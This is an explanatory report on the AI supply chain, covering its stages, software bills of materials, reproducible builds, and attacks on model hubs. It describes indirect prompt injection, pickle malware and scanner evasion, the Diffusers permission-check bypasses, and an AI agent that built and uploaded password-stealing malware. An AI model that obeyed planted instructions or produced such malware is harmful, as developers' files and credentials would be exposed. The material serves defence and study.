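# The AI supply chain: its stages and where each can be compromised

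## What is the AI supply chain, and what are its stages?

The AI supply chain is all the third-party data, models, software, hardware and services that a working AI system depends on. The term extends "software supply chain", which in computer security means the libraries, tools and services that a program's developer takes from others. AI adds parts that ordinary software lacks, above all the model itself, a very large file of numbers that one company may produce, another alter and a third run. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the chain for large language models (the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants) by the people in it, the files they pass on, the ways one file derives from another, and the stages of development. An attacker who gains control of one part may be able to affect everyone who builds on it.

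### A request followed forward

Suppose a developer's build fails because the tools that turn her source code into a working program stop with an error. She types "fix the failing build" into a coding agent. An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one such agent, gives a similar example. When told to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again.

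Between these steps, the agent software on her machine has to send requests to the model, which usually runs somewhere else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this exchange for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines her request with standing instructions, a description of her working environment and a list of available tools, and sends it all to a web address. A server there arranges this material into the text that the model reads. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured instruction that the agent software executes, for example to run a command. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends it all again. One request can take many such rounds.

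Several parties contribute to each round. The agent's vendor writes the standing instructions and the built-in tools. The developer can add tools from other suppliers, who still control what those tools do. In Codex, the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can use, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

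Her text then goes to a web address, which is a setting in Codex. The address may belong to the provider, which sells access to the model, or to an API router, which receives requests and forwards them to one of several providers. If there is a router, its operator handles both her text and the model's reply. The provider decides which model answers and may also write part of the prompt. On OpenAI's own service, for example, the server supplies the system message, which has the highest priority, and the developer's side supplies the tool list and the other instructions.

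The provider relies on an inference server, which it may not own. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. For example, Microsoft's catalog entry *FW Kimi K2.5* offers a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI that runs on the servers of Fireworks AI, a company that specializes in inference. Microsoft tells customers that it shares data with Fireworks under this arrangement and leaves them to judge whether their own compliance rules permit it.

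The AI supply chain ends at the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine what the model does. Whoever operates the inference server loads the weights from a file and could load a different file instead.

The reply travels back the same way, and the agent acts on it. Claude Code can run any command the developer could run from her terminal, subject to the permissions she has set. Anyone who can alter the reply can therefore propose commands to run on her machine.

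### The weights followed back

In training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit many examples. A base model is a model as its developer released it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The weights behind a product may have gone through several rounds of training at different firms, and the customer may know only the last.

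This happened in March 2026 with Composer 2, a model that the coding-tool company Cursor launched as its own. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* recounts how a developer intercepted the product's network traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Within hours, a Cursor executive confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's openly available model. In a post that Dataconomy reproduced, he said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model. Moonshot backed this explanation and described an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*; a Cursor co-founder called the failure to mention the base model in the launch post "a miss".

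Kimi K2.5 is itself based on an earlier model. According to Microsoft's catalog, Moonshot made it by continuing to train Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion tokens (small units of text or image). Control over Composer 2's weights is therefore shared by Cursor, which did the latest training, Moonshot, which did the earlier rounds, and everyone who wrote or published the material that Moonshot trained on. The token count doesn't show where that material came from.

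This case involved no attack, but a customer who relied on the launch post would have traced the supply chain no further than Cursor. The correction also depended on luck, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again.

### Integrity, confidentiality, availability

Security specialists sort harms under these three words. Loss of integrity means someone has changed a part of the system without authority, so it no longer does what its users expect. In the build example, the changed part could be the weights, a tool, or a reply in transit. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of joint guidance from eight countries, cites a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library and its users installed cryptocurrency-mining malware along with it.

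Loss of confidentiality means that information reaches someone who should not have it. Agents increase this risk because the output of each tool goes into the conversation, and Codex sends the whole conversation so far with every new request. If the agent has read a file containing a password, the password can reach every party on the request's path.

Part of the AI supply chain can become unavailable without an attack, either because it stops working or because its supplier no longer offers it. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. OpenAI also said it would not provide Cursor with future models in the meantime, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models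 from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. The damage looks limited. Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's share at about 5% of user traffic, and users can keep access by entering their own OpenAI key or sending requests through a cloud gateway such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Using a gateway adds another company to the supply chain.

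### Six layers

The links in these two traces fall into six layers.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Records of who made a file, from what and by what steps | Each party, for its own part |
| Training data | The text, code and images from which a model learns | Publishers, dataset compilers, the model's developer |
| Adaptation | Changes to a base model: fine-tuning, added weights, conversion to smaller formats | The developer, firms downstream, volunteers who publish modified models |
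| Inference infrastructure | The servers, chips and software that run the model | The provider or a hosting company |
| Agent toolchains | The agent's software, its tools and the packages it installs | The agent's vendor, tool authors, the user |
| API routing | Services that carry requests and replies between user and provider | Router operators and resellers |

Provenance is a record that runs across the other five layers, rather than a stage where work such as training takes place. Much of the checking relies on two tools, hashes and signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the value. A signature is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key approved a given file. A recipient can use either one to confirm that a file is the one the source published.

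Neither covers anything that happened before publication, a limit the eight agencies state explicitly for datasets. If someone poisons a dataset, meaning they place material in it to change what the trained model does, and the unsuspecting publisher then signs it, the signature is valid even though the data is bad. Only a record of the earlier steps would help, and only if whoever kept it was honest and attentive.

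Provenance applies throughout the supply chain, though it can also be modelled as separate stages. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language model into 32 stages, including one each for data provenance, model signing and model provenance. It does this because an attacker can falsify a record to disguise poisoned data, and a record with too much detail can reveal how a company's systems are built. Records do need protecting as well as keeping, but treating them as stages suggests that provenance work ends when its stage does. The Composer 2 problem spanned several parts of the chain. The missing record concerned adaptation, the clue appeared in network traffic, and the people left uninformed were customers at the end of the chain.

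### How others divide the chain

The joint guidance has the most official backing. The March 2026 version revises an earlier Australian publication. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarises the changes and lists the partners as agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

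This suits a buyer because each risk comes with a question to ask a vendor, such as how it verifies that nobody has compromised a saved model. It also gives software and hardware more attention than the six layers above, which spread ordinary software packages across several layers and include chips under "infrastructure".

Adaptation has no heading of its own in the agencies' guidance. Fine-tuning appears under models, once as a reason to test more often, because behavior may drift, and once as a remedy that can disrupt hidden malware. The "third-party services" category differs from the rest because it is based on who owns a component rather than what the component does. It ranges from cloud storage to a contractor who builds and manages the whole system, and a router would also have to go there. The agencies refer readers to more specific advice on the risks of AI agents.

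The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, divides the supply chain by the parties' roles. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) separates model generation from model integration and consumption, and looks at data, model, application and infrastructure on each side. This split makes it easier to work out who is responsible for what. It also gives enough attention to training, which the six layers cover least well. The coalition describes, for instance, an insider who alters a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and then forces the training run to restart from it. This attack doesn't involve the training data or anything done after release.

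The coalition's division between generating and consuming models is hard to apply in the middle of the chain. Fine-tuning falls on both sides, and so can a company. Cursor consumed Kimi K2.5 and generated Composer 2 from it, so it is both a producer and a consumer, but a customer who knows that still has to find out what happened between the two models. Routing is also hard to place. The coalition covers the channels between application and model, but a business that sits on such a channel and chooses among providers neither generates a model nor, in the usual sense, consumes one.

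How we divide the supply chain has some effect on how much evidence we can find for each part. Huang and colleagues sorted research from 2018 to 2024 by the component at risk and counted 218 papers on artifacts (data, models, prompts and code), 66 on applications, 11 on the platforms that host and serve models, and 8 on the tools that build and deploy them. Their count ends before most of the work on coding agents. The small number of papers on hosting is also weak evidence that hosting is safe.

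### Suppliers, users and ordinary input

Only some attacks on AI systems are supply chain attacks. Batzolis and colleagues divide attackers into outsiders without legitimate access, insiders at the developer, intermediaries who control files in transit, and end users. They treat end users separately because the defenses differ. A company can check inputs, filter outputs and restrict permissions to defend against a user who types something designed to make the model misbehave, but these measures don't repair a model that was altered before the company received it.

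A rough test for a supply chain attack is whether the attacker changed something that the system's builder had chosen to depend on. Altering the model weights on a hosting company's server meets this test. Wording a spam message to slip past a filter does not, because the filter is still exactly as its supplier delivered it. The eight agencies nevertheless list such evasion attacks among supply chain risks, reasoning that developers should build in resistance to unusual inputs before deployment. That definition seems too broad, since almost any weakness in a model would count by the same reasoning.

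Indirect prompt injection is harder to classify. In this attack, text enters the system as data, and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose the agent, while fixing the build, reads an error message from a software package, and the message contains a hidden instruction to upload the developer's files. If the package's maintainer planted the instruction, or someone who had taken over the maintainer's account did, a supplier is compromised. But if a stranger left the same words in a public bug report that the agent opened, no supplier is compromised, even though the text in the conversation may be identical. The coalition treats both as supply chain threats, along with injection through web search and retrieved documents. This makes sense for defenders, who have to protect the same point of entry either way, but it is less useful for working out who should have prevented the attack.

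The line blurs further because input can later become training data. A web page is ordinary input when an agent reads it, but it becomes training data when a developer's crawler collects it for the next model. The coalition warns that attackers may post material for crawlers to collect. User feedback can also become training data, so Batzolis and colleagues draw a loop from the application back to the training data. A user who rates answers dishonestly also becomes a supplier of bad data once the company trains on those ratings.

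## How does it differ from a conventional software supply chain?

A conventional program begins as source code, which programmers can write and read. Almost every project also relies on other people's code, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. A build turns all of this code into a package that a computer can run. The publisher signs the package and uploads it to a repository, where users can install it. When someone finds a flaw, the maintainers correct the source, rebuild the package and release the new version as a patch.

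A conventional software supply chain can be compromised through malice or by accident, and *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), gives a well-known case of each. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders planted malware in the update process of a network-management product and so gained access to thousands of companies and the US government. Log4Shell was an accidental vulnerability in Log4j, a common Java component. Its developers had added a feature for innocent reasons, but a stranger could use it to run code on a server by typing a short text into a web form. Patching was slow because Log4j sat as many as twelve layers down in other programs' dependencies.

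### Lists, rebuilds and build levels

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published on July 29, 2026, with partners from thirteen other countries. It has 17 data fields, of which eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, license, hash and relationship to other components, and nine describe the list itself. If another vulnerability like Log4Shell is found, a company with good SBOMs could search them for the affected component. If the component isn't listed, the company should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect it.

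Unlike an SBOM, a reproducible build can show whether someone tampered with the build. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies" of the result. An outsider can repeat the build and compare the new file's hash with the published file's. If the hashes match, the publisher's build machine added nothing that the outsider's didn't.

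A matching rebuild doesn't show that the source is safe, since a bug in the source will appear in every copy. Rebuilding can also reproduce a compromise if both parties use the same bad tools, as Muto and Suzaki warn in a paper listed by Reproducible Builds (2026). Choi and colleagues, whose work is covered in the same report, point out that a signed SBOM may not match the software it came with. They propose that customers regenerate the SBOM themselves and compare the two.

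Reproducibility used to be rare and is now close to normal in some open-source systems. In 2024, up to 93% of the packages in Nix, a package collection, came out identical when rebuilt. An undated test page from Reproducible Builds gives a figure of 96.3% for the coming release of Debian, a version of Linux, on standard PC processors. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the team had begun to block new packages that can't be reproduced and existing packages that stop being reproducible. A follow-up message, *Re* (Gevers, 2026), said there would be exceptions.

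SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades the build process instead of repeating it. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, though anyone can easily forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
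| L3 | A hardened service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

A badly written program can reach SLSA L3, because the levels certify only that the package was built from the stated source by the stated process. SLSA version 1.2 has a separate track for how a project manages its source code.

### Where the model differs

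Models are harder to inspect than conventional software. Most installed programs arrive in compiled form, which ordinary users can't read, but the source exists somewhere, and a specialist can often work out what a compiled program does by taking it apart. With a model, as Chaudhuri and colleagues note, people mostly have to try a small fraction of the possible inputs and observe the results. Google (2025) calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights". The origin of Composer 2, for instance, came to light through its network traffic, not its weights. "Uninspectable" is a little too strong, since researchers can identify some of what a model's internal numbers represent, but they can't use this to rule out an unwanted behavior.

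Training data works partly like code, in that it shapes what a model does. If many of the examples that a coding model learns from use an outdated encryption method, the model may recommend that method even though no programmer told it to. But unlike a line of code, which has a definite effect, a training example usually shifts the model's weights only slightly, in combination with many others. Researchers use poisoning experiments to try to measure how many bad examples it takes to change a model's behavior.

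People can't review data as they review code, which makes this problem worse. Moonshot used 15 trillion tokens for Kimi K2.5. If they were all text, at three words to every four tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 85,000 years to read them. Version control is also weaker for data. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that cleaning, copying or extending a dataset often changes its contents without anyone giving it a new version number.

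Retraining a model is harder than rebuilding a software package and less likely to reproduce the original. To reproduce Composer 2, an outsider would need Moonshot's data, Cursor's data and the computing power that both companies used. Even then, the weights would probably differ. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. Engineers can make both repeatable, but it is harder to control rounding, which depends on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Large training runs spread such additions over many chips, which may not combine their results in the same order each time, and the small differences carry into every later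 step.

Two training runs without tampering can therefore produce files with different hashes, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Chaudhuri and colleagues add practical obstacles: developers often train models in improvised steps that no central file records, and some training software lets them feed in new data or code during a run. They call reproducible training "much more difficult" rather than impossible. Some later steps are easier to repeat. For example, converting finished weights to a smaller format takes far less computing and can often produce the same file twice.

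Security advisories, which tell users which versions of a component are vulnerable and where to get the fix, also work poorly for flaws in a model's behavior. If Kimi K2.5 tended to write insecure code, Composer 2 might have inherited the tendency, or Cursor's further training might have weakened or removed it, and the only way to find out would be to test Composer 2. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, because a program can contain a vulnerable component and never run the vulnerable part, but its maintainers can still replace the component. A model's developer can train it further, change its standing instructions, filter its answers or withdraw it, and only withdrawal is certain to stop the behavior.

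Many AI users receive a service and never have the model file. The developer with the failing build can compute the hash of the agent program on her machine, but she has no file to check for the model she is using. Users of other cloud software also lack the files to check, so the difference is one of degree. CISA lists cloud services among the hard cases for SBOMs because the software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the customer.

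Finally, a model's output can become an instruction to software, as when a coding agent calls a tool. If the call installs another package, no supplier signed the command, because it didn't exist until the model wrote it. The new package then becomes part of the developer's supply chain, and an SBOM from the agent's vendor could not have listed it. Conventional programs sometimes generate commands too, but their programmers normally decide in advance what form those commands can take.

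### Tracing a bad line and a bad behavior

A library that unpacks compressed archives might contain a line that fails to check whether a file's name points outside the destination folder, so a malicious archive can overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. A maintainer can write a small test that triggers the fault every time. If the test passes on version 4.1 and fails on version 4.2, with 1,000 commits (individual recorded changes) between them, she can test the middle commit, discard the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeat. Ten tests are enough to find the commit that introduced the fault, since halving ten times can separate 1,024 possibilities.

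She now has the line, the date, the account that submitted it and perhaps a reviewer's comments. She corrects the line and releases version 4.3, and users with SBOMs can check whether they have version 4.2. But the commit doesn't show whether the flaw was deliberate or whether someone had stolen the contributor's account. If an attacker altered the build but not the source, she will find no bad commit and will have to compare the published package with a fresh build.

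Suppose a coding model occasionally writes programs that switch off the safety check confirming that a website is what it claims to be. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the fault doesn't appear every time. If it appears in 3 of 200 trials, or 1.5%, a repair is hard to confirm. Even if the true rate is still 1.5% after an attempted fix, the next 200 trials will all come out clean about one time in twenty (0.985^200 ≈ 0.049).

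The investigator first has to establish that the model is responsible. The cause could also be the agent's standing instructions, a document the agent read, or a server running different weights from the ones she expects. If she works for a customer, she can test the instructions and documents but probably not the server.

If she works for the model's developer, she can test the checkpoints saved during training and halve the range, much as the maintainer did. But the model may have processed billions of tokens between checkpoints, and the behavior may have grown from 0.2% to 1.5% without a clear starting point, so at best she can narrow the search to a stretch of training. If the behavior was already present in a base model from another company, she also needs that company's checkpoints.

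She then searches the data from that stretch and finds many programs with the check switched off. Most have a good reason, such as testing a website on the programmer's own machine. Statistical methods can estimate which examples influenced the model most, but to confirm an estimate she would have to pay to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the behavior goes away. Because training runs vary randomly, one retrained model might not be enough to confirm it. Even if she ends up with a model that behaves better, she may not be able to establish why it behaved badly.

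### A bill of materials for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, an attempt to extend the SBOM to models and data. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It sorts 50 elements into seven clusters. The right-hand column below lists some of what would remain unknown even if a supplier filled in every element honestly.

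| Cluster | What it records | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the list, when and with which tool | Whether the list is accurate |
| System level properties | Components, data flows, outside services, intended use | What an outside service does with a given request |
| Models | Producers, hash, earlier models, training methods, license | How the model responds to untested inputs |
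| Datasets properties | Sources, collection, cleaning, labeling, sensitivity | Which examples caused a behavior, or whether any are poisoned |
| Infrastructure | Software needed to run the system, with a link to a hardware list | Whether the server is running that software today |
| Security properties | Protective measures, certifications, known vulnerabilities | Flaws that nobody has reported |
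| Key performance indicators | Security test results, uptime, speed | Behavior that the tests don't cover |

The list would have helped with Composer 2. A complete entry would have named both Kimi K2.5 and Moonshot, because the list's model description covers the earlier model that a developer fine-tuned, and its producer element can name every company involved in training. The list would have helped the investigator with the insecure code much less. She would learn where to look and whom to ask, but not which examples taught the model to switch off the check.

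A supplier can also follow the guidance and leave important fields empty. If the person writing the list has no access to the model file, the model's hash should read "unknown". A company that builds a product on someone else's hosted model will often be in this position.

The G7 elements are meant to supplement the general SBOM elements, and CISA's July document refers readers to them without adding any AI fields of its own. The two are not fully consistent, since CISA wants one producer for each component, whereas the G7 allows several for a model. CISA's document also covers AI software but lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code, so a supplier could argue that weights and datasets are not code and list only the programs around them.

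Both documents are voluntary. In its summary, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis nevertheless expects the G7 elements to become part of contracts and procurement, and sees some overlap with the documentation that the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Ordinary SBOMs are already compulsory in some places. US law requires one from companies seeking approval for many internet-connected medical devices, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes them part of a product's technical documentation. In January 2026, however, the US government withdrew rules requiring suppliers to vouch for the security of software they sold to federal agencies.

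The working group considered adding an element for how much a system can decide on its own but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules. That seems a significant gap for agents, because the same model can do far more damage if it can run commands than if it can only answer questions. A buyer comparing two products would want to see this difference quickly. The French agency ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), says the document is likely to change as AI develops.

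### The case for treating AI as ordinary software

The G7 document states that "AI systems are also software systems," and some specialists think this matters more than the differences. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025) sets out Google's view that existing security measures should readily adapt to AI because its development resembles that of other software. The comparison works quite well. Training takes the place of the build, the datasets and training software are the dependencies, and the finished model is the package.

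Known attacks also support this view. The malicious models that researchers found in 2023 and early 2024 contained ordinary code that could steal data or let an attacker into the user's machine. Dealing with that code didn't require understanding the weights, and Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend a safer file format. LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call many different models, has suffered compromises of a kind familiar from other software. In June 2026 a contributor to the Reproducible Builds mailing list described waves of malware in a community collection of Linux packages. In every case he examined, the malware came from npm, a large public repository, in packages that ran a program automatically during installation. An AI company's developers can also install such a package, and a stolen password can give an attacker access to model weights just as it can to source code.

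So a company that worries about hidden behavior in its models but neglects its packages, passwords and build servers has its priorities wrong. The word "readily" is harder to accept, because Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the higher SLSA levels are particularly hard to reach for models, whose training is long, resource-intensive and difficult to isolate. Even a model at L3 could have learned something harmful from its data, just as a package at L3 can contain a bug, and users would find the problem in the model much harder to detect.

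Chuvakin himself warns against applying the conventional model of risk to AI unchanged. He names three differences: the reliance on data, the opacity of models and a greater emphasis on provenance. The third mostly follows from the other two, since people who can't read a model have to rely more on records of how its developers made it. Chaudhuri and colleagues found it difficult to add such records to training processes that were already running, and they advise companies to begin by giving every dataset and model a unique identifier and a version that nobody can change.

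## Can a user tell where a downloaded model came from?

A user can sometimes tell who published a model and whether the file has changed since, but seldom what went into it. Most people who download a model's weights get them from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face, which held about 3.27 million public model repositories in late November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

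The word "provenance" runs together four questions, and the usual kinds of evidence answer different ones.

| Evidence | Who published it? | Has it changed since? | What was it made from? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No | Yes, if the hash comes from a source the user trusts | No | No |
| Signature | Yes, if the user knows whose key or account to expect | Yes | No | No |
| Model card | Only the uploader's word | No | Only the uploader's word | Only the uploader's word |
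| Signed training record | Shows who signed the record | Yes, if the record includes the file's hash | Yes, if the signer was honest and thorough | No, though it helps an investigator |

A hash on the same page as the download is weak evidence, because someone who could replace the file could probably replace the hash too. An impostor can also sign a fake model with his own key, and the signature will be valid. A signature therefore only helps a user who knows whose signature the model should carry, such as OpenAI's, and notices if it doesn't.

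A model card is the description published with a model, usually covering its training, intended uses and limits. The uploader can write anything in it, copy it from another model or leave out unfavorable details. A signed training record is harder to fake later, because it ties a list of inputs to one file.

### What comes with the weights

A model repository is a folder of files. Besides the weights, it usually holds a configuration file, which specifies the kind of model the loading software should build, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes. Many include a chat template, a small script that formats conversations and that attackers can misuse. Some include ordinary Python programs.

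Just loading a model's weights can run a stranger's code if the weights are stored in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call almost any function on the machine. The loader carries them out as it reads the file, before the user runs the model.

In 2024, the security company JFrog reported in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that it had found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden when loaded. Most looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, and JFrog considered ten "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica story reposted by l33tdawg (2024). Hugging Face had not flagged any of the roughly 100 models.

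Hubs can scan pickle files for suspicious instructions, but attackers can evade the scanners. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* describes two models from February 2025 that attackers got past Hugging Face's scanner by compressing the files in an unusual way. A format that cannot hold instructions is safer. Safetensors, a common one, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. PyTorch, the library most developers use to train and run models, still reads pickle, but recent versions block arbitrary instructions by default.

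Changing the weight format doesn't protect a user from the Python programs in a repository. These programs are often there for a legitimate reason. If a developer invents a new kind of model, the standard libraries can't yet build it, so she supplies the missing code along with the weights. Hugging Face's libraries control whether this code runs with a setting called trust_remote_code. It is off by default, and the library should then stop and show a message that the repository contains code the user needs to read and approve. If she turns the setting on, even just to get rid of the message, she has in effect agreed to run a stranger's program with whatever access her own programs have.

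### The Diffusers flaws

For a time, leaving the setting off was not enough to stop a model repository from running code through Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound. Users download the library about 7 million times a month. On July 27, 2026, Zaban and Shani (2026), who work for the security company Zafran, described in *FaceHugger* several ways a repository could run code without the user's permission.

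Diffusers loads a model in two phases. It first fetches the repository's configuration from the hub, checks whether the repository requires custom code to run, stops if the user hasn't allowed that, and downloads the remaining files. In the second phase, it reads the configuration again, this time from the local copy, then finds and runs any custom code. Only the first phase included the permission check, so to bypass it, an attacker needed custom code that only the second phase would find.

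One of the flaws, CVE-2026-45804, depended on timing. Diffusers requested the configuration and the remaining files separately, and each request fetched the latest version at that moment. If the repository's owner switched to a malicious configuration between the two requests, the library checked the harmless version and ran the malicious one. In Zafran's tests, the gap between requests was about 0.3 seconds, and the attack was possible only when the user didn't already have the files.

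An attacker would be unlikely to hit a particular person this way, but someone who controlled a popular repository could repeat the switch until it caught someone. If 10,000 people a day downloaded the model for the first time, at an even rate, an average of 0.035 of them would do so during any one 0.3-second gap, so the attacker could expect a victim after about 29 switches.

The remaining flaws did not depend on timing. In CVE-2026-44827, the two phases used different rules to decide what counted as custom code, so the check missed a file that the loader then ran. CVE-2026-44513 covers three related cases. In one, the check searched the file list of one repository while the code came from another. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, so Diffusers skipped the download phase, which included the check.

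Zaban and Shani attribute all of these flaws to a gap between the time of checking and the time of use, which arose because the library split one download into two requests. That explains the first flaw but not the others, which an attacker could still have exploited if the whole repository had arrived at once. More convincingly, OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-44513* attributes the flaws to the developers having put the check in the download function instead of at the point where the library loads code.

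Version 0.38.0 moved the check to that point. Zaban and Shani date the release to April 30, six weeks after they reported the first two flaws; Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to May 1. Users had nearly three months to update before the full account appeared, and Zaban and Shani report no attack that used the flaws. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers advised anyone who couldn't update to use only audited sources and check local copies for unexpected Python files.

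Zafran also found a related flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, that affects users who have turned on trust_remote_code. In some cases the library reads the configuration from one version of a repository but fetches the code from a newer one, so users may run code that differs from what they reviewed. Transformers prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

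This flaw exposes a weakness in the permission itself, which covers a repository whose owner can change it at any time. Users can protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting one exact version by its identifier. Both requests then return files from the same version, and later changes don't reach the user until she chooses to accept them. ThreatRoundup describes an account that published two language models with Windows malware attached to the end of the file, where nothing would run it, until an update on November 26, 2026, added the trigger. A user who had pinned an earlier version would still have had the malware on her disk, but nothing would have run it. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is already harmful, as it would have been with the Diffusers flaws that didn't depend on timing.

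### Two impersonations

An attacker can avoid all this engineering by asking the user to run a program. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy's model card was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to start the model by running a script from the repository. On Windows, the script downloaded malware that collected browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

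The trust_remote_code setting made no difference here because the user ran the script herself. The model card made the fake more believable because the attackers had copied accurate text into it.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers. The evidence is strong for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. HiddenLayer gives no comparable breakdown of the downloads, and a download doesn't mean that anyone ran the script, so the number of victims is unknown, though it could be large even if it is far below 244,000.

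HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script under another account, several of them named after popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

Popularity is therefore poor evidence of who made a model. Attackers also fake it on a larger scale. In late November 2026, JFrog found a campaign that used fake pages on Hugging Face and GitHub to spread malware disguised as game cheats. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the accounts involved had given one another about 340,000 GitHub stars, or roughly 200 per repository.

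The second impersonation was less successful but may matter more in the long run. On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a modified version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. In *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the findings. The agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing a company's defenses that attackers have also used in real intrusions, as Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes.

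The fake Llama contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, which could start in several ways. One was through custom model code, which ran if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. Another was through a pair of pickle files, which PyTorch 2.6 and later would have blocked by default. The program sent what it found to a repository on Hugging Face itself, so a company that watched only for connections to unfamiliar websites could easily have missed it.

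Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it and published the agent's secrets, including a database password and a key for an AI service. This leak let JFrog learn a lot about the operation, though it did not identify the person directing the agent.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a fake Mistral model that had no weights, so scanners that look for dangerous pickle files had nothing to examine. Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

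The failed campaign shows that an agent could try a second approach within hours of the first, and that the absence of a warning doesn't mean a model is safe. One campaign isn't enough to show that AI agents have made such attacks common. A model with no weights would have failed the simplest test of whether it was a Mistral model, but the program would have run before anyone could try that test.

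### Signing a model

In October 2023 Google proposed that developers sign their models with Sigstore, a set of free tools for signing software. Signing normally requires a developer to keep a secret key safe for years. Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived key by tying the signature to an identity. A developer proves her identity by logging in to an existing account, and an automated system proves its identity in a similar way.

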